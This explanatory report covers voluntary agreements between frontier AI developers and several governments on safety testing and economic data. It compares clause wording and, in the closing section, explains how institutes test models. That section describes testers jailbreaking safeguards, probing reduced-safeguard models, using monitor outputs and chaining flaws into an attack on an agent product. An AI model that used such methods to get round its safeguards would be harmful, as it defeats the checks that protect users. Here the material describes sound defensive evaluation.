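# Agreements between AI developers and governments on safety testing and economic data

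## What are these agreements, and who has signed them?

Since August 2024, the companies that build the most capable AI models, known as frontier developers, have signed agreements with national governments on safety testing. These developers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. They signed first with the United States and the United Kingdom, and later with Japan, Australia, South Korea and Singapore. Under the agreements, government scientists test some models, sometimes before public release, and the developers share what they know about their systems' abilities and risks. A few agreements also give governments data on how people use AI in their work. Most of the agreements are memoranda of understanding, and almost all are voluntary.

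### What a memorandum of understanding is

A memorandum of understanding (MoU) is a signed statement of what two parties intend to do together, and it usually has no legal force. The MoU that the Australian Government (2026) signed with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is typical. Under its closing terms, it is "a statement of intent" without legal effect. If Anthropic stopped sharing information, ministers could complain in public or end the cooperation, but they could not enforce the MoU in court.

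MoUs still have practical advantages. A minister can sign one without passing a law, and the two sides don't have to agree in advance on what happens if one of them falls short. The Australian government describes its MoUs with AI companies in modest terms, as high-level arrangements that set expectations, signal an intent to collaborate and build relationships (GovTech Review, *Federal government signs AI MOU with Microsoft*).

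The public MoU, where there is one, may not contain everything the two sides have agreed. The British MoUs are "without prejudice to any binding agreements", and the Australian ones allow for separate arrangements on particular subjects. A developer that gives a government an unreleased model will presumably want confidentiality terms, which could well be binding.

### Why a government needs the developer's consent

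Governments do this work mostly through safety institutes, which are public bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. The two most important here are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the US Commerce Department. Both have changed their names since 2023. They test, for example, whether a model could help someone break into a computer network. This testing is called a pre-deployment evaluation when outsiders do it before the developer releases the model.

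A pre-deployment evaluation depends on the developer because, until release, the model runs only on computers the developer controls, and nobody outside can query it without permission. Neither American nor British law gives the institutes a general right to demand access. The US executive order of June 2026 set up a federal review of the most capable models, but that review is voluntary.

Once a model is released, a tester can buy access like any other customer, but customers get a version that refuses dangerous requests. If it refuses to write an attack program, the tester learns something about its refusals but little about whether it could have written the program. Measuring the underlying ability requires a reduced-safeguard model, a version with some or all of the refusals and filters removed, and for most leading models only the developer can supply one. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding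 Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement from CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says that developers "frequently" provide models with reduced or removed safeguards.

Some developers publish their models for anyone to download, and a government can test those without an agreement. For example, CAISI has published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that releases its models this way. The agreements matter for companies that keep their models on their own servers, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do with their strongest ones.

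### From voluntary commitments to the first agreements

The idea that outsiders should test models before release predates the signed agreements. In July 2023 seven American companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, including one to have both internal and external experts test their systems before release. In November 2023 the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where a group of governments and developers agreed that governments should take part in testing the next generation of models.

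The first AI safety institutes date from the same months. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute around the Bletchley summit. The US AI Safety Institute followed from President Biden's executive order on AI that autumn. The Japan AI Safety Institute (2025) attributes its founding in February 2024 to the summit and to the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 effort to write common principles for AI developers.

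The companies had now accepted testing in principle, but they had not agreed on which models would be tested, how long before release, or with which safeguards switched off. In April 2024 Politico reported that most of the leading developers had still not given the British institute the early access it expected.

The US AI Safety Institute announced separate memorandums of understanding (MoUs) with OpenAI and Anthropic on 29 August 2024. NIST called them the first of their kind between the US government and industry in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Each MoU set up a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after their public release, and for joint research on how to evaluate models and reduce their risks. The institute also planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies, working closely with its British counterpart.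 NIST presented the agreements as building on the 2023 executive order and the companies' voluntary commitments. The announcement did not include the text of either MoU.

### How the agreements spread

Britain came next, with a different kind of agreement. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the ministry to which UK AISI belongs, signed broad partnerships with developers and published them. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) is signed by Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) followed in July. The published version has no signatures, but OpenAI (2025) named the signatories as Kyle and its chief executive, Sam Altman. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind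 on AI opportunities* (2025) followed in December and runs for 36 months.

These British texts are mostly about bringing AI into public services, speeding up science and, in OpenAI's case, building data centres, with little on safety testing. British testing began before these public MoUs, so their dates don't show when access started. The Anthropic text refers to a research collaboration that will "continue", and the OpenAI text refers to an "existing partnership" with the institute. The UK and US institutes had also jointly evaluated Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024, as Anthropic recounted when it opened its Tokyo office.

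Google DeepMind may well have signed two MoUs. On the day DSIT published its MoU with the company, Isaac and Larter (2025) announced a new MoU between the company and the institute on foundational safety and security research in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*. That subject is much narrower than what the DSIT text covers, and they described the research partnership as one part of the company's broader collaboration with the government.

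The Japan AI Safety Institute itself signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and published a short summary of each. The Anthropic agreement, summarized in *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました。* (2025), covers an exchange of information and good practice on evaluation methods. The OpenAI agreement, summarized in *米OpenAI社とMOCを締結しました。* (2026), adds cybersecurity and industry-specific safety questions. Both agreements are called a "memorandum of cooperation", and neither summary mentions access to unreleased models.

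In April 2026, Australia followed the British pattern of signing broad, published agreements that cover safety as one topic among several. Under its MoU with Anthropic, the government will use the Anthropic Economic Index, the company's regular data on how people use Claude, to help study the economic effects of AI. According to Anthropic's account of the deal, the company will also take part in joint safety and security evaluations. Australia then signed an agreement with Microsoft that, unusually, includes research with Australia's safety institute on emotional dependence on companion chatbots (Australian Government, 2026). OpenAI seems to have no equivalent MoU with the Australian government.

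On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced further US agreements, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* announced an agreement with UK AISI the same day. Insurance Journal linked the timing of the US agreements to officials' alarm at the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, and to the Trump administration's July 2025 pledge to work with companies to vet models for national security risks. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. NIST wrote that the parties to the 2024 agreements had renegotiated them to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the OpenAI and Anthropic partnerships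 now "reflect updated MOUs". Neither NIST nor the spokesperson said when the agreements changed or described what was different.

South Korea and Singapore joined later in 2026. They are interested partly in testing models in local languages, since a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may not refuse it in Korean or Malay. Anthropic agreed with Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT to evaluate model safety in Korean with the Korean institute, and to exchange information on cyber threats that involve AI. In Singapore, Anthropic had already worked with local institutions on tests in English, Mandarin, Malay and Tamil before it signed an MoU on testing and evaluation with the Ministry of Digital Development and Information in October. Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of policy for the region, said in The Business Times' *Anthropic works to bring frontier AI models ‘on soil’ in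 Singapore* that the MoU does not give Singapore priority access to models before their commercial release.

Official or company pages confirm the following agreements:

| Date | Parties | Subject | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 August 2024 | US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) with OpenAI and, separately, with Anthropic | Access to major new models before and after release; joint research. Since renegotiated | Announcement by NIST |
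| 13 February 2025 | UK (DSIT) with Anthropic | Public services, science, security research, data on AI use | Full text from DSIT |
| 21 July 2025 | UK (DSIT) with OpenAI | Adoption of AI, infrastructure, exchange of technical information | Full text from DSIT |
| 29 October 2025 | Japan AI Safety Institute with Anthropic | Evaluation methods | Summary by the Japan AI Safety Institute |
| 11 December 2025 (publication) | UK (DSIT) with Google DeepMind | Public services, science, security research, priority technical access for UK AISI | Full text from DSIT |
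| 1 April 2026 | Australia with Anthropic | Safety exchanges, data on AI use, infrastructure, skills | Full text from the Australian Government |
| 23 April 2026 | Australia with Microsoft | Infrastructure, safety research, cybersecurity, skills | Full text from the Australian Government |
| 5 May 2026 | US (CAISI) with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Testing before and after release, with a focus on national security | Announcement by NIST |
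| 5 May 2026 | UK AISI with Microsoft | Testing of models and safeguards | Announcement by Microsoft |
| 29 May 2026 | Japan AI Safety Institute with OpenAI | Evaluation, benchmarks, cybersecurity | Summary by the Japan AI Safety Institute |
| June 2026 | South Korea (Ministry of Science and ICT) with Anthropic | Safety evaluation in Korean, cyber threats | Announcement by Anthropic |
| 13 October 2026 | Singapore (Ministry of Digital Development and Information) with Anthropic | Safety evaluation, economic research, adoption of AI | Brief notice by Anthropic |

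The list is probably incomplete, because the parties don't have to announce a voluntary MoU. The evidence for some further agreements comes from press reports. MLex's *South Korea's AI Safety Institute, OpenAI sign MOU on AI safety* (2026) reports that Korea's safety institute signed an MoU with OpenAI in June 2026. The Korean ministry counted it as OpenAI's fourth agreement with a national institute, after those with the US, the UK and Japan. DigitalToday reported that the agreement extended an October 2025 MoU between the ministry and OpenAI. Malay Mail (2026) reported a 12 June MoU between Microsoft and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, which includes work on a policy framework for trusted access to frontier models.

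Some MoUs between governments and AI companies fall outside this group. Singapore signed one with OpenAI in May 2026. The announcement by its digital ministry, MDDI, describes an applied AI laboratory, training for engineers and teachers, and a commitment by OpenAI of more than S$300 million, but contains nothing on safety testing.

Anthropic has signed with all six governments in the table, and xAI with one. Anthropic's readiness to sign has a commercial side. It signed in Tokyo the week it opened its office there, announced its Korean MoU alongside a new Seoul office, signed in Singapore the day before it launched its office there, and was preparing a Sydney office when it signed with Australia. This expansion gives the company a reason to want a good relationship with each government, apart from what the testing might find, though it doesn't make the safety work insincere.

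### New names and new missions

An institute's mission shapes what it looks for, and the American and British missions both changed in 2025. The British change came first, on the day of the Anthropic MoU. The government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech, but would gain a team on criminal misuse, shared with the Home Office. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, pointed out that the institute had earlier studied topics such as the manipulation of public opinion and had invited grant applications on them. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, insisted that its focus had been security from the start. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, objected that the government risked leaving "a whole range of harms" unaddressed.

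Meyer also thought, tentatively, that the institute no longer appeared to be looking at AI that escapes human control. Ten months later, however, the Google DeepMind MoU provided for joint research with the institute on "AI safety, security and societal resilience", and for exchanges on the economic effects of AI. The institute did drop its work on bias, but its partnerships still cover much more than weapons and crime, so it is easy to read too much into the new name.

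The US AI Safety Institute became CAISI in June 2025, and reports from November 2026 call it CAISSI. Axios reported that people expected it to pivot from AI safety to AI acceleration under President Trump, but it kept testing models. The change is clearer in NIST's descriptions of its work. In 2024, NIST said the institute's task was to "advance the science of AI safety" and address the risks of advanced AI. By May 2026, NIST described CAISI as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing, with a focus on national security and an interest in how American AI compares with other countries'. The new agreements support testing in classified settings, and evaluators from other parts of government may take part.

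Staff have moved between the American institute and Anthropic, one of the companies it tests. Elizabeth Kelly, who led the institute when it signed the 2024 agreements, has since joined Anthropic, according to Insurance Journal. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, was CAISI director for four days in 2026 before officials reportedly pushed him out. Chris Fall replaced him.

Australia's institute is at a much earlier stage. On 25 May 2026, the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) described it as "currently being established". Anthropic and Microsoft had both already promised to work with it by then. A promise of joint evaluations means little until the institute has people who can carry them out, so the early Australian MoUs are better read as plans than as descriptions of current testing.

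The overview concerns another sort of agreement, one between governments. Australia and the UK intend to share information on emerging AI capabilities and good testing practice, do joint research, and support an international network of such institutes. The Australian Government's *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026) set up a similar arrangement in March. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding between the Government of the United States of America*, a technology agreement with the UK, provides for staff exchanges between CAISI and UK AISI.

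The Australia-UK agreement appeals to Australia because its institute is young and Britain has years of testing experience that it lacks. But the developers are not parties to the agreement, and the overview does not say whether British testers may share what they learn from a company's unreleased model.

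## What do the published texts commit the parties to?

Five of the agreements in the table above are public in full. Each contains very little that anyone could enforce, and much of what the parties commit to would be hard to check. Google DeepMind's MoU with the UK comes closest to a definite promise about testing, because the company is to give UK AISI priority technical access to its frontier models. The other four have looser wording on safety, and the firmest clause in Australia's MoU with Anthropic is about data centres.

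### Four texts compared

Three of the texts below come from DSIT. The Australian one, *Memorandum of understanding between the Australian Government and Anthropic on collaboration* (2026), comes from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (DISR), which represents the Australian government in the agreement.

| Subject | UK–Anthropic | UK–OpenAI | UK–Google DeepMind | Australia–Anthropic |
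|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | None mentioned | None mentioned | "Priority technical access" to frontier models for UK AISI | None mentioned |
| Information exchange | Continued research with UK AISI on capabilities and security risks | Collaboration on capabilities and risks, which "may include" a new information-sharing programme | "Enhanced" exchange with UK AISI on capabilities and their effects | "Technical exchanges and collaborations" with safety institutions |
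| Economic data | "Leveraging" the Anthropic Economic Index, as one opportunity to explore | None mentioned | Economic effects, as a topic of the exchange | "Drawing on" the Anthropic Economic Index, with attention to four industries |
| Public services | Exploring AI tools for online government information and services | Identifying uses across government, possibly in justice, defence and education | Exploring a "Gemini for Government" offer; possible engineering help | Exploring help with the public service's AI plan |
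| Infrastructure | Securing supply chains and future infrastructure, as one opportunity to explore | Identifying routes to British infrastructure goals | Support for automated laboratories | Alignment with data-centre expectations; energy planning; forecasts of needs |
| Duration | Not stated | Not stated | 36 months | Not stated |
| Legal effect | Voluntary, not binding | Voluntary, not binding | Voluntary, not binding | Statement of intent, no legal effect |
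| Procurement | No prejudice to future decisions | No prejudice to future decisions | No advantage or disadvantage in competitions | No preference in procurement, grants or regulation |
| Personal data | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | None exchanged without a data-sharing agreement | Not mentioned |

None of the four texts mentions testing a model before its release, although that is the best-known purpose of these agreements. UK AISI was already testing models when DSIT signed its MoUs, but a reader of the MoUs alone would learn little more than that some kind of partnership existed.

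The Google DeepMind text contains the firmest commitments of the four. Besides the access clause, DSIT lists subjects on which the company is to exchange information with UK AISI, including "indicators of accelerating AI progress", economic effects and emerging security risks. Signs of accelerating progress could be especially valuable to a government because a developer can see how much of its own research its models are doing and outsiders mostly can't.

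However, the text does not define a frontier model, give a number of days before release, or cover reduced-safeguard models. It also does not specify whom UK AISI has priority over. Getting a model before paying customers, before other governments, or just ahead of academic researchers would each count as priority. The clause on science is more exact. British researchers are to get priority access to a set of tools, four of which are named, including AlphaGenome and WeatherNext, so a scientist whom the company turned away could at least cite the clause.

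An access clause would also have been relevant to Anthropic's conduct. In September 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the company had declined to submit its latest model to the British institute. DSIT's published text of the MoU does not rule this out. Under it, the two sides "will continue their research collaboration" on capabilities and security risks, which they can do without access to any particular model. Anthropic may have gone against an unpublished understanding, or no such understanding may have existed.

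### How firm is the wording?

A former official of CFIUS, the US committee that screens foreign investments for national security risks, has suggested judging such clauses by the standards for CFIUS agreements. The official was writing in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* about the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary statement that six American companies signed with President Trump in September 2026. The official argued that any government lawyer would strike "believe" and "should" from a CFIUS agreement, because nobody could ever show that a company had broken such a promise, and said that "will" and "shall" are better. American law also requires CFIUS agreements to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable.

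The four MoUs do well on the choice of "will", which occurs all through them. The trouble is the verb that comes next, which is often "collaborate" or "explore". Here are the main forms of words, from roughly the firmest to the weakest:

| Wording | Example | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| "will align" | Anthropic, on its Australian operations and the data-centre expectations | Whether a particular data centre meets the expectations |
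| "providing" | Google DeepMind, on technical access for UK AISI | Whether UK AISI had a particular model, if either side discloses it |
| "will continue", "will collaborate" | Anthropic and OpenAI, on research into risks with the UK | Whether any joint work exists, but not whether it is enough |
| "will seek to" | Google DeepMind, on a version of Gemini for England's national curriculum | Whether the product appears, though its absence would break no promise |
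| "explore" | Anthropic, on work with Australia's public service | Whether the parties talked |
| "may include" | OpenAI, on an information-sharing programme with UK AISI | Nothing, since doing it and not doing it both fit the text |

By this ranking OpenAI's MoU is the weakest on safety. In DSIT's text, OpenAI and the government "will collaborate" to improve understanding of capabilities and security risks and to reduce those risks. The specific activities are all listed after the words "may include": a larger partnership with UK AISI, the information-sharing programme, joint safety research and work on safeguards. OpenAI could do none of these and still be in line with the MoU. OpenAI doesn't necessarily do less in practice than Google DeepMind, since OpenAI already had a partnership with UK AISI and the soft wording may only reflect legal caution.

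The Australian text lists safety exchanges and the Economic Index among the ways in which the parties "intend to cooperate and align efforts", so its clauses on both express only an intention. The data-centre clause has firmer wording, under which Anthropic supports the government's published expectations for data centres and "will align its Australian operations" with them. This clause had little to apply to when Anthropic signed. According to a brief for ministers, DISR's *Meeting with Mr Dario Amodei* (2026), the United States was the only country where Anthropic was building its own data centres.

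Three weeks later, Australia got firmer wording on safety from Microsoft. Under DISR's *Memorandum of understanding between the Australian Government and Microsoft on collaboration* (2026), the company "will engage in technical exchanges and collaborative research" with safety institutions, including on methods for evaluating high-risk capabilities. This text has no access clause either. It is also unclear which Microsoft company made the promise. The president of Microsoft Australia and New Zealand signed the memorandum, and under its closing terms Microsoft "may work with Microsoft Corporation", the American parent, to pursue its aims. If the local business is the signatory, the company that builds the models has promised nothing. Google's position is clearer, since the party to the British MoU is Google LLC in California.

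The governments promise even less than the companies. In the Anthropic MoU, the British government agrees to prioritize public needs, privacy and trust when it develops AI services. None of the four texts requires a government to publish test results, report to its parliament or review whether the MoU is working. They also do not name a person or committee to keep track, which would have been easy to add and would not have required legal force.

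The only "shall" in the four texts is in the data-protection clause of the Google DeepMind MoU. Under that clause, the parties shall handle any shared data in line with privacy law, and shall not pass personal data between them without a data-sharing agreement. The first part restates the law, but the second suggests that the two sides foresaw sharing data and expected to need a further agreement for some of it.

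### What "not legally binding" means

The three British MoUs are "voluntary, not legally binding", and the Australian one "is not intended to have legal effect". The difference in phrasing hardly matters, because courts in both countries generally enforce an agreement only if the parties meant to create legal obligations. A written statement that they did not is normally enough to decide the question.

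The British texts are also "without prejudice to any binding agreements", so they leave any contracts between the parties unchanged. If OpenAI had already signed a confidentiality contract with the British government, for example, neither side could argue that the looser MoU had replaced it. The Google DeepMind version covers "existing or future" agreements. Lawyers add this kind of phrase as a routine precaution, so it doesn't prove that a contract exists.

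Such contracts could bind the parties, but they would probably serve mainly to protect secrets, personal data and money. Government testers who handle an unreleased model may learn trade secrets and find ways around its safeguards, so a developer will want them to keep both confidential. A government may want the same protection for classified test material. If personal data changes hands, a data-sharing agreement would set out who may use it and for what. A department that buys the developer's products would need a separate contract for the purchase. Nothing public suggests that a developer has accepted a binding duty to hand over its new models for testing.

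An MoU can also have further non-binding documents under it. On the day DSIT published its MoU with Google DeepMind, AISI announced a "research MOU" with the company in *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*. It covers shared access to data and ideas, joint publications and dedicated work by the two teams, and AISI described it as part of DSIT's broader partnership. This supports the impression from Isaac and Larter that there are two MoUs.

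The Google DeepMind MoU has a 36-month term, but it isn't binding, so either side could withdraw earlier without penalty. The term does set a date, around the end of 2028, by which someone has to decide whether to renew. The other three texts have no such date and could lapse in practice without anyone having to announce it.

### Where the announcements go further than the texts

Anthropic's public account of its Australian MoU describes firmer commitments than the MoU itself contains. Anthropic (2026) announced that it would share its findings on model capabilities and risks, "participate in joint safety and security evaluations" and share Economic Index data with the government. The signed text provides for "technical exchanges and collaborations" to promote a shared understanding of capabilities and risks, and for "drawing on" the Index to examine how AI affects productivity, the economy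 and society. It contains no provision for joint evaluations and no promise to hand over data.

A joint evaluation requires Anthropic to let Australian testers work with one of its models, perhaps before release, while a technical exchange could be just an afternoon presentation. The data commitment could also vary in what it requires. Anthropic already publishes reports from the Index, and officials could use those without receiving anything that isn't public.

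The Australian government was more careful. In *New agreement on AI collaboration with Anthropic*, the two ministers responsible, Ayres and Charlton (2026), mentioned neither joint evaluations nor shared data. They wrote of Anthropic's "intent" to work with the safety institute and of "options for future collaboration", which is close to the signed wording. They used the word "commitment" for the data-centre clause. DISR's web page goes slightly beyond the signed text by listing things that Anthropic "will" do, such as work with the safety institute and help study AI's economic effects, but it does not list joint evaluations.

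One possible innocent explanation for the gap is that Anthropic announced what it expected later arrangements under the MoU to contain. Documents that Australian departments released under freedom of information law give this some support. The MoU allows the parties to make separate arrangements on particular subjects. In the brief for ministers, DISR compared it to a "head agreement", a short document that sets out the main points and leaves the details for later. DISR wrote that departments and Anthropic would "possibly" negotiate further collaborations, and gave AI safety as an example. Anthropic wrote that the Australian deal mirrors its arrangements with the American, British and Japanese institutes, and in the American and British cases the practice goes well beyond the public texts.

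The two sides were also working on a second document. On 13 March 2026 Simon Writer, an acting deputy secretary at DISR, circulated an email titled "Updated MOU and Confidentiality Deed" (DISR, 2026). A confidentiality deed is a formal legal document that would normally bind whoever signs it. Twelve days later Writer sent Anthropic a final draft of the MoU and another file, marked "mutual", with the government's comments. DISR blacked out that file's title, but the surrounding emails trace back to the 13 March message, so it is very likely the confidentiality deed. "Mutual" would mean that each side keeps the other's information confidential.

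Officials also drew up an agenda for a one-hour technical meeting with Anthropic on safety. The topics included how the company tests for misuse, how it monitors models after release, and how it would report a crisis that threatened public safety. This looks like preparation for real cooperation, because governments usually negotiate confidentiality deeds to see unpublished information.

Still, the innocent explanation has limits. The released papers don't show whether anyone signed the deed, and a promise to keep information secret doesn't oblige anyone to share it. DISR blacked out nearly all of the reasoning in the submission that asked the minister to approve the MoU. The only draft of the MoU among the papers has the same safety clause as the signed version, word for word, so it doesn't show whether either side ever proposed something stronger. For now, Anthropic's announcement is the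 only source for the joint evaluations.

There is a similar but smaller gap between Anthropic's announcement of its British MoU, a year earlier, and the signed text. Anthropic wrote that the collaboration "will also establish best practices" for the use of frontier AI in the public sector. In the signed text, "the aim will be to advance" them, which describes an effort rather than a result.

### Safety in the same document as investment

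All four texts cover public services and infrastructure as well as safety. The Australian MoU with Anthropic has nine clauses, not counting the introductory ones. Two touch on safety, and three deal with energy, data centres and forecasts of infrastructure needs. OpenAI's British MoU has a section on infrastructure before its section on risks. The infrastructure section mentions the company's possible part in AI Growth Zones, the areas that the British government has set aside for data centres.

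The Australian papers partly show how this mixture came about. Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, met Amodei in New Delhi on 18 February 2026. His brief, which DISR (2026) released, puts major investments that would benefit the country and add to the electricity grid first among Australia's aims. A commitment by Anthropic to work on frontier AI safety and security is further down the list. The ministers' brief for the signing again put investment first, and officials recommended the MoU as a way to present Australia as "an attractive place to invest".

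The data-centre clause, or at least its final wording, seems to have been added late. Emails released by the prime minister's department, PM&C (2026), show that on 3 February a DISR official asked other departments for objections to what she called the final drafts of MoUs with leading AI companies. On 10 March, Writer asked Anthropic to discuss how the MoU could recognize the government's expectations for data centres. The government published those expectations on 23 March and signed the MoU on 1 April. DISR had consulted Anthropic while writing the expectations, so the company's firmest promise was to meet standards on which it had already given its views.

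Australian officials were able to get a "will" into the text on data centres, a subject they cared about, at short notice. They could be specific because they had a written standard to point to. The safety clause has no "will", and one reason may be that the Australian safety institute was still being set up and had little to ask for yet. This doesn't prove that Australia gave up stronger safety wording in return for data centres.

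Bundling safety testing with investment has advantages for the safety side. A head of government is more likely to turn up for a deal that includes investment, and a young safety institute gets a formal link to a developer that it might struggle to get alone. The drawback is that a minister unhappy about testing has to complain to a company whose data centres and software the government also wants.

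### The promises of no special treatment

Because of this mixture, each text has a clause to keep the MoU separate from government purchasing. The MoUs with Anthropic and OpenAI use the clumsy wording "does not prejudice against future procurement decisions", which presumably means that signing should count neither for nor against the company. Under the clearer Google DeepMind text, taking part will "neither advantage nor disadvantage" the company or its affiliates in competitive processes, and the parties don't intend to do anything that could create a conflict of interest in later procurement. DSIT (2025) added in its press notes that the MoU includes no financial commitments.

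Australia's clause is the broadest, ruling out preferential treatment in grants and regulatory decisions as well as in procurement. While Anthropic and DISR were exchanging drafts, they were also arranging a meeting on copyright in the same email thread, and the government had not yet decided how copyright law should apply to AI. Under the clause, Anthropic could not claim that the MoU entitled it to a favourable decision, though a good relationship could still make ministers more sympathetic.

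The British case shows how difficult these clauses are to check. After signing the MoU, whose main project is AI tools for online public services, Anthropic worked with DSIT on how to bring AI into government services. DSIT then selected the company to help build and pilot an AI assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website. Anthropic described the project as building on the MoU. The clause doesn't prevent a signatory from working for the government, and DSIT may well have thought Anthropic's offer was the best. But a company that has spent months with a department will usually understand what officials there want better than its rivals do, even if the department follows the clause exactly.

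In other cases the MoU itself describes the commercial relationship. Google DeepMind and Google Cloud are to explore a "Gemini for Government" offer for British departments, and the same document disclaims any advantage in competitions. Australia's MoU with Microsoft refers to their existing purchasing arrangement, through which Microsoft intends to keep working with the public service.

### Agreements without a public text

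The American agreements deal most directly with testing, but their texts don't appear to be public, so NIST's announcements are the best official evidence of what they contain. NIST said each of the 2024 MoUs "establishes the framework" for the institute to receive major new models before and after release. That is closer to a testing agreement than anything in the four published texts, but a framework could still leave the developer free to decide each time whether to send a model. NIST did not explain what makes a model "major" or how early the institute would receive it.

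The 2024 and 2026 announcements give no sign that the government can require a change or delay a release after a test. In 2024 the institute planned to give the companies feedback on "potential safety improvements". In 2026 NIST wrote that the agreements support information-sharing and "voluntary product improvements". The 2026 agreements provide for classified testing and do seem to involve more of the government. Evaluators from other agencies regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes.

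NIST also wrote that the drafters had left enough flexibility to respond quickly to advances in AI. That is sensible for a technology that changes every few months, but flexible wording usually means fewer fixed duties. Neither the original MoUs nor the renegotiated ones are publicly available, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI and Anthropic now have more or fewer obligations to the government than they did in 2024.

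Some secrecy is easy to justify, since a full agreement might reveal which dangerous abilities the government tests for and how. But British practice suggests that not everything needs to be secret. DSIT publishes a general text and keeps the working arrangements private. An American equivalent could at least state which models the agreements cover and whether a developer may refuse.

Singapore's MoU with Anthropic, too, is known mostly from what the parties have chosen to describe. The Tribune's *Anthropic opens office in Singapore, partners with government on AI safety* reports that the company "plans to" hold technical exchanges on model evaluation, testing standards and incident response, and to share research and data with the government. On the day of the signing, K Shanmugam, Singapore's coordinating minister for national security, asked AI companies for more. In an interview quoted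 in CNA's *Anthropic opens Singapore office, signs AI safety agreement with government*, he said the government wants "full transparency immediately" when something goes wrong. Sellitto said in The Business Times that Anthropic would share information about incidents of concern "as quickly as we responsibly can", which lets Anthropic decide how quickly is responsible.

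## How does a government test a model under an agreement?

The published MoUs contain almost nothing about how a test works. The best accounts come from reports that the institutes and developers released afterwards. In most of them, the two sides divide the decisions the same way. The developer chooses whether to submit a model, which version to send and what to change after seeing the results. The institute chooses which dangers to test for and designs the tests. How much it finds depends heavily on how long it has access to the model and whether the developer has switched off the model's refusals.

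### Notice and time

A test starts when the developer tells the institute that a new model is coming. The developer can decide not to, as when Anthropic kept Claude Mythos 5.1 out of UK AISI's pre-release testing in 2026 (eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*).

Testers rarely disclose how long they had access to a model. In autumn 2024 the American and British institutes, then known as US AISI and UK AISI, jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They published an unusually full technical report, but described only a "limited period of access" before the release on 22 October, without giving the number of days (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

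OpenAI disclosed more about a longer collaboration. According to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The work over those roughly three months covered two products and several prototypes, so UK AISI probably had much less time with the finished GPT-5.

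The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that, under the US executive order of June 2026, the government asks participating developers for access to covered frontier models for up to 30 days before "trusted partners", a group of selected companies, receive them. Because 30 days is a maximum, a two-day window would also comply. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the classified threshold for covered models and decides which models meet it, but developers can decline to take part.

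A short window limits what testers can find, because people get better at using a model as they work with it. The two institutes acknowledged in 2024 that ordinary users, with more time, would probably discover better techniques and more thorough ways around the safeguards. When CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user, its testers found two flaws that they at first thought were useless to an attacker. After further analysis, they saw how to combine the flaws with another technique into a working attack. A team with only a few days might well have stopped at the first conclusion.

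### What the developer hands over

In the simplest arrangement, the institute accesses the model through an interface. Its software sends text to the model and receives the answer. The model runs on computers the developer controls, and the institute never holds a copy of it.

Testing a model with its normal safeguards mostly measures its refusals, which are often easy to get around. In the 2024 test, both institutes routinely got past Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safeguards with jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. A government therefore needs to know what a model could do for someone who gets past its safeguards, and testing a version with reduced safeguards is the most direct way to find out.

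By 2025 the two leading developers were giving testers much more than an interface. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes models with every level of protection, from none to the full set. Testers could work out an attack on an unprotected model first and then refine it against stronger and stronger defences. These are the main forms of access that the two companies have described, with the one they have not:

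| Form of access | What it allows testers to measure | Documented use |
|---|---|---|
| Model with normal safeguards | What it refuses, and how easily a user can get around that | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024 |
| Reduced-safeguard model | What the model is able to do | OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 |
| Prototype safeguards | Weaknesses that the developer can still fix before launch | OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 |
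| Output of the monitoring systems | Why a filter caught one attack and missed another | Anthropic's filter scores; the written reasoning of OpenAI's monitor models |
| Internal documents | Which parts of the defences deserve attention | OpenAI's guidance on biological misuse; Anthropic's safeguard designs and lists of known weaknesses |
| Individual protections switched off | Whether each layer works without the others | OpenAI, which also disabled its system for banning accounts |
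| Model weights | Almost anything, including how the model behaves after retraining | Neither company lists this |

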